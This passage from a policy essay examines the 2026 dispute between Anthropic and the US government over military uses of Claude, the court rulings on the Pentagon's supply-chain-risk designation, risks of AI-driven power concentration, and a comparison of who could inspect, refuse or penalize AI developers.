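The government and Anthropic were already in a dispute over whether the company could restrict how the military used Claude. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security.

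Anthropic challenged this in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

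In this case, several parties limited each other. Anthropic declined to serve some military purposes, the Pentagon penalized it for refusing, and one court found that the government had gone too far. If the government had its own frontier laboratory, it would not have needed a company's permission, and without courts to turn to, Anthropic would have had to give in or accept whatever punishment followed.

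People who worry about concentrated power disagree about who had too much of it in the dispute. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call the dispute "a warning shot" of how such dangers will materialise. They reserve "extreme" for cases in which a small group uses AI to gain power, severely disempowers most people, and entrenches itself so that nobody can meaningfully reverse the outcome. By that standard, the dispute was far from a catastrophe, since judges could still rule against the government. But mass surveillance and obedient weapons are among the tools a would-be dictator would want most.

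The government also has a serious argument. Voters didn't choose Anthropic's managers, and a company that can change or disable a military system has power that most democracies would not want to give a private supplier. This is close to Forethought's worry about hidden loyalties in military AI. The usual remedies would be several suppliers, independent checks of the models and laws on surveillance. The Pentagon's designation didn't create those laws, so a company's terms of service remained the main limit on these uses.

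Such a limit may also weaken as the number of suppliers grows. Suppose a government wants help with something dangerous and needs only one capable supplier to agree. If each supplier would independently refuse half the time, the chance that the plan is blocked falls from 50% with one supplier to about 3% with five. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse. Real companies' decisions would be correlated, because their employees talk to each other and one refusal can embarrass the rest, so the true figure for five would be higher. Even so, having more developers protects the public much better against an ambitious company than against the government.

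Refusing the government is also becoming more expensive for AI companies. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum that ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Companies may still refuse, but they all now know they could lose government contracts if they do.

### Who could inspect, refuse or punish

Neither the accord nor the Dialogue gave anyone new power to stop a developer. But each side in the June order and the Pentagon dispute already had some power it could use without the other's consent.

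| | White House accord | Global Dialogue | US government, Anthropic and the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could inspect a model | Auditors hired by each company | Nobody | Government testers, by agreement with developers |
| Who could refuse a model or its use | Each company's own managers and board | Countries, but only within their borders | The government could block models, and Anthropic could decline some military uses |
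| Who could impose a cost | Nobody under the accord, though prosecutors could if a company broke the law | Nobody, apart from public criticism | The government, through export controls and contracts, subject to the courts |
| What changed by early December 2026 | Companies set dates for teams, auditors and standards | No known decision about a model | Anthropic withdrew two models for over two weeks and strengthened their security |

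The last column shows more restraint, but only some of it was about safety. The same government that made Anthropic improve its security also punished it for trying to limit surveillance and autonomous weapons. Whoever can penalize a company for carelessness can just as effectively penalize it for caution, so much depends on who holds that power and who can overrule them.

Foreign governments are missing from that column too. European banks and ministries depended on decisions made in San Francisco and Washington, and had no court to appeal to. An agreement that let a few trusted outsiders examine a blocked model would have given them a role without handing over the model. It might also have helped the US government, because allies would accept an order more readily if their own experts had seen the reason for it.
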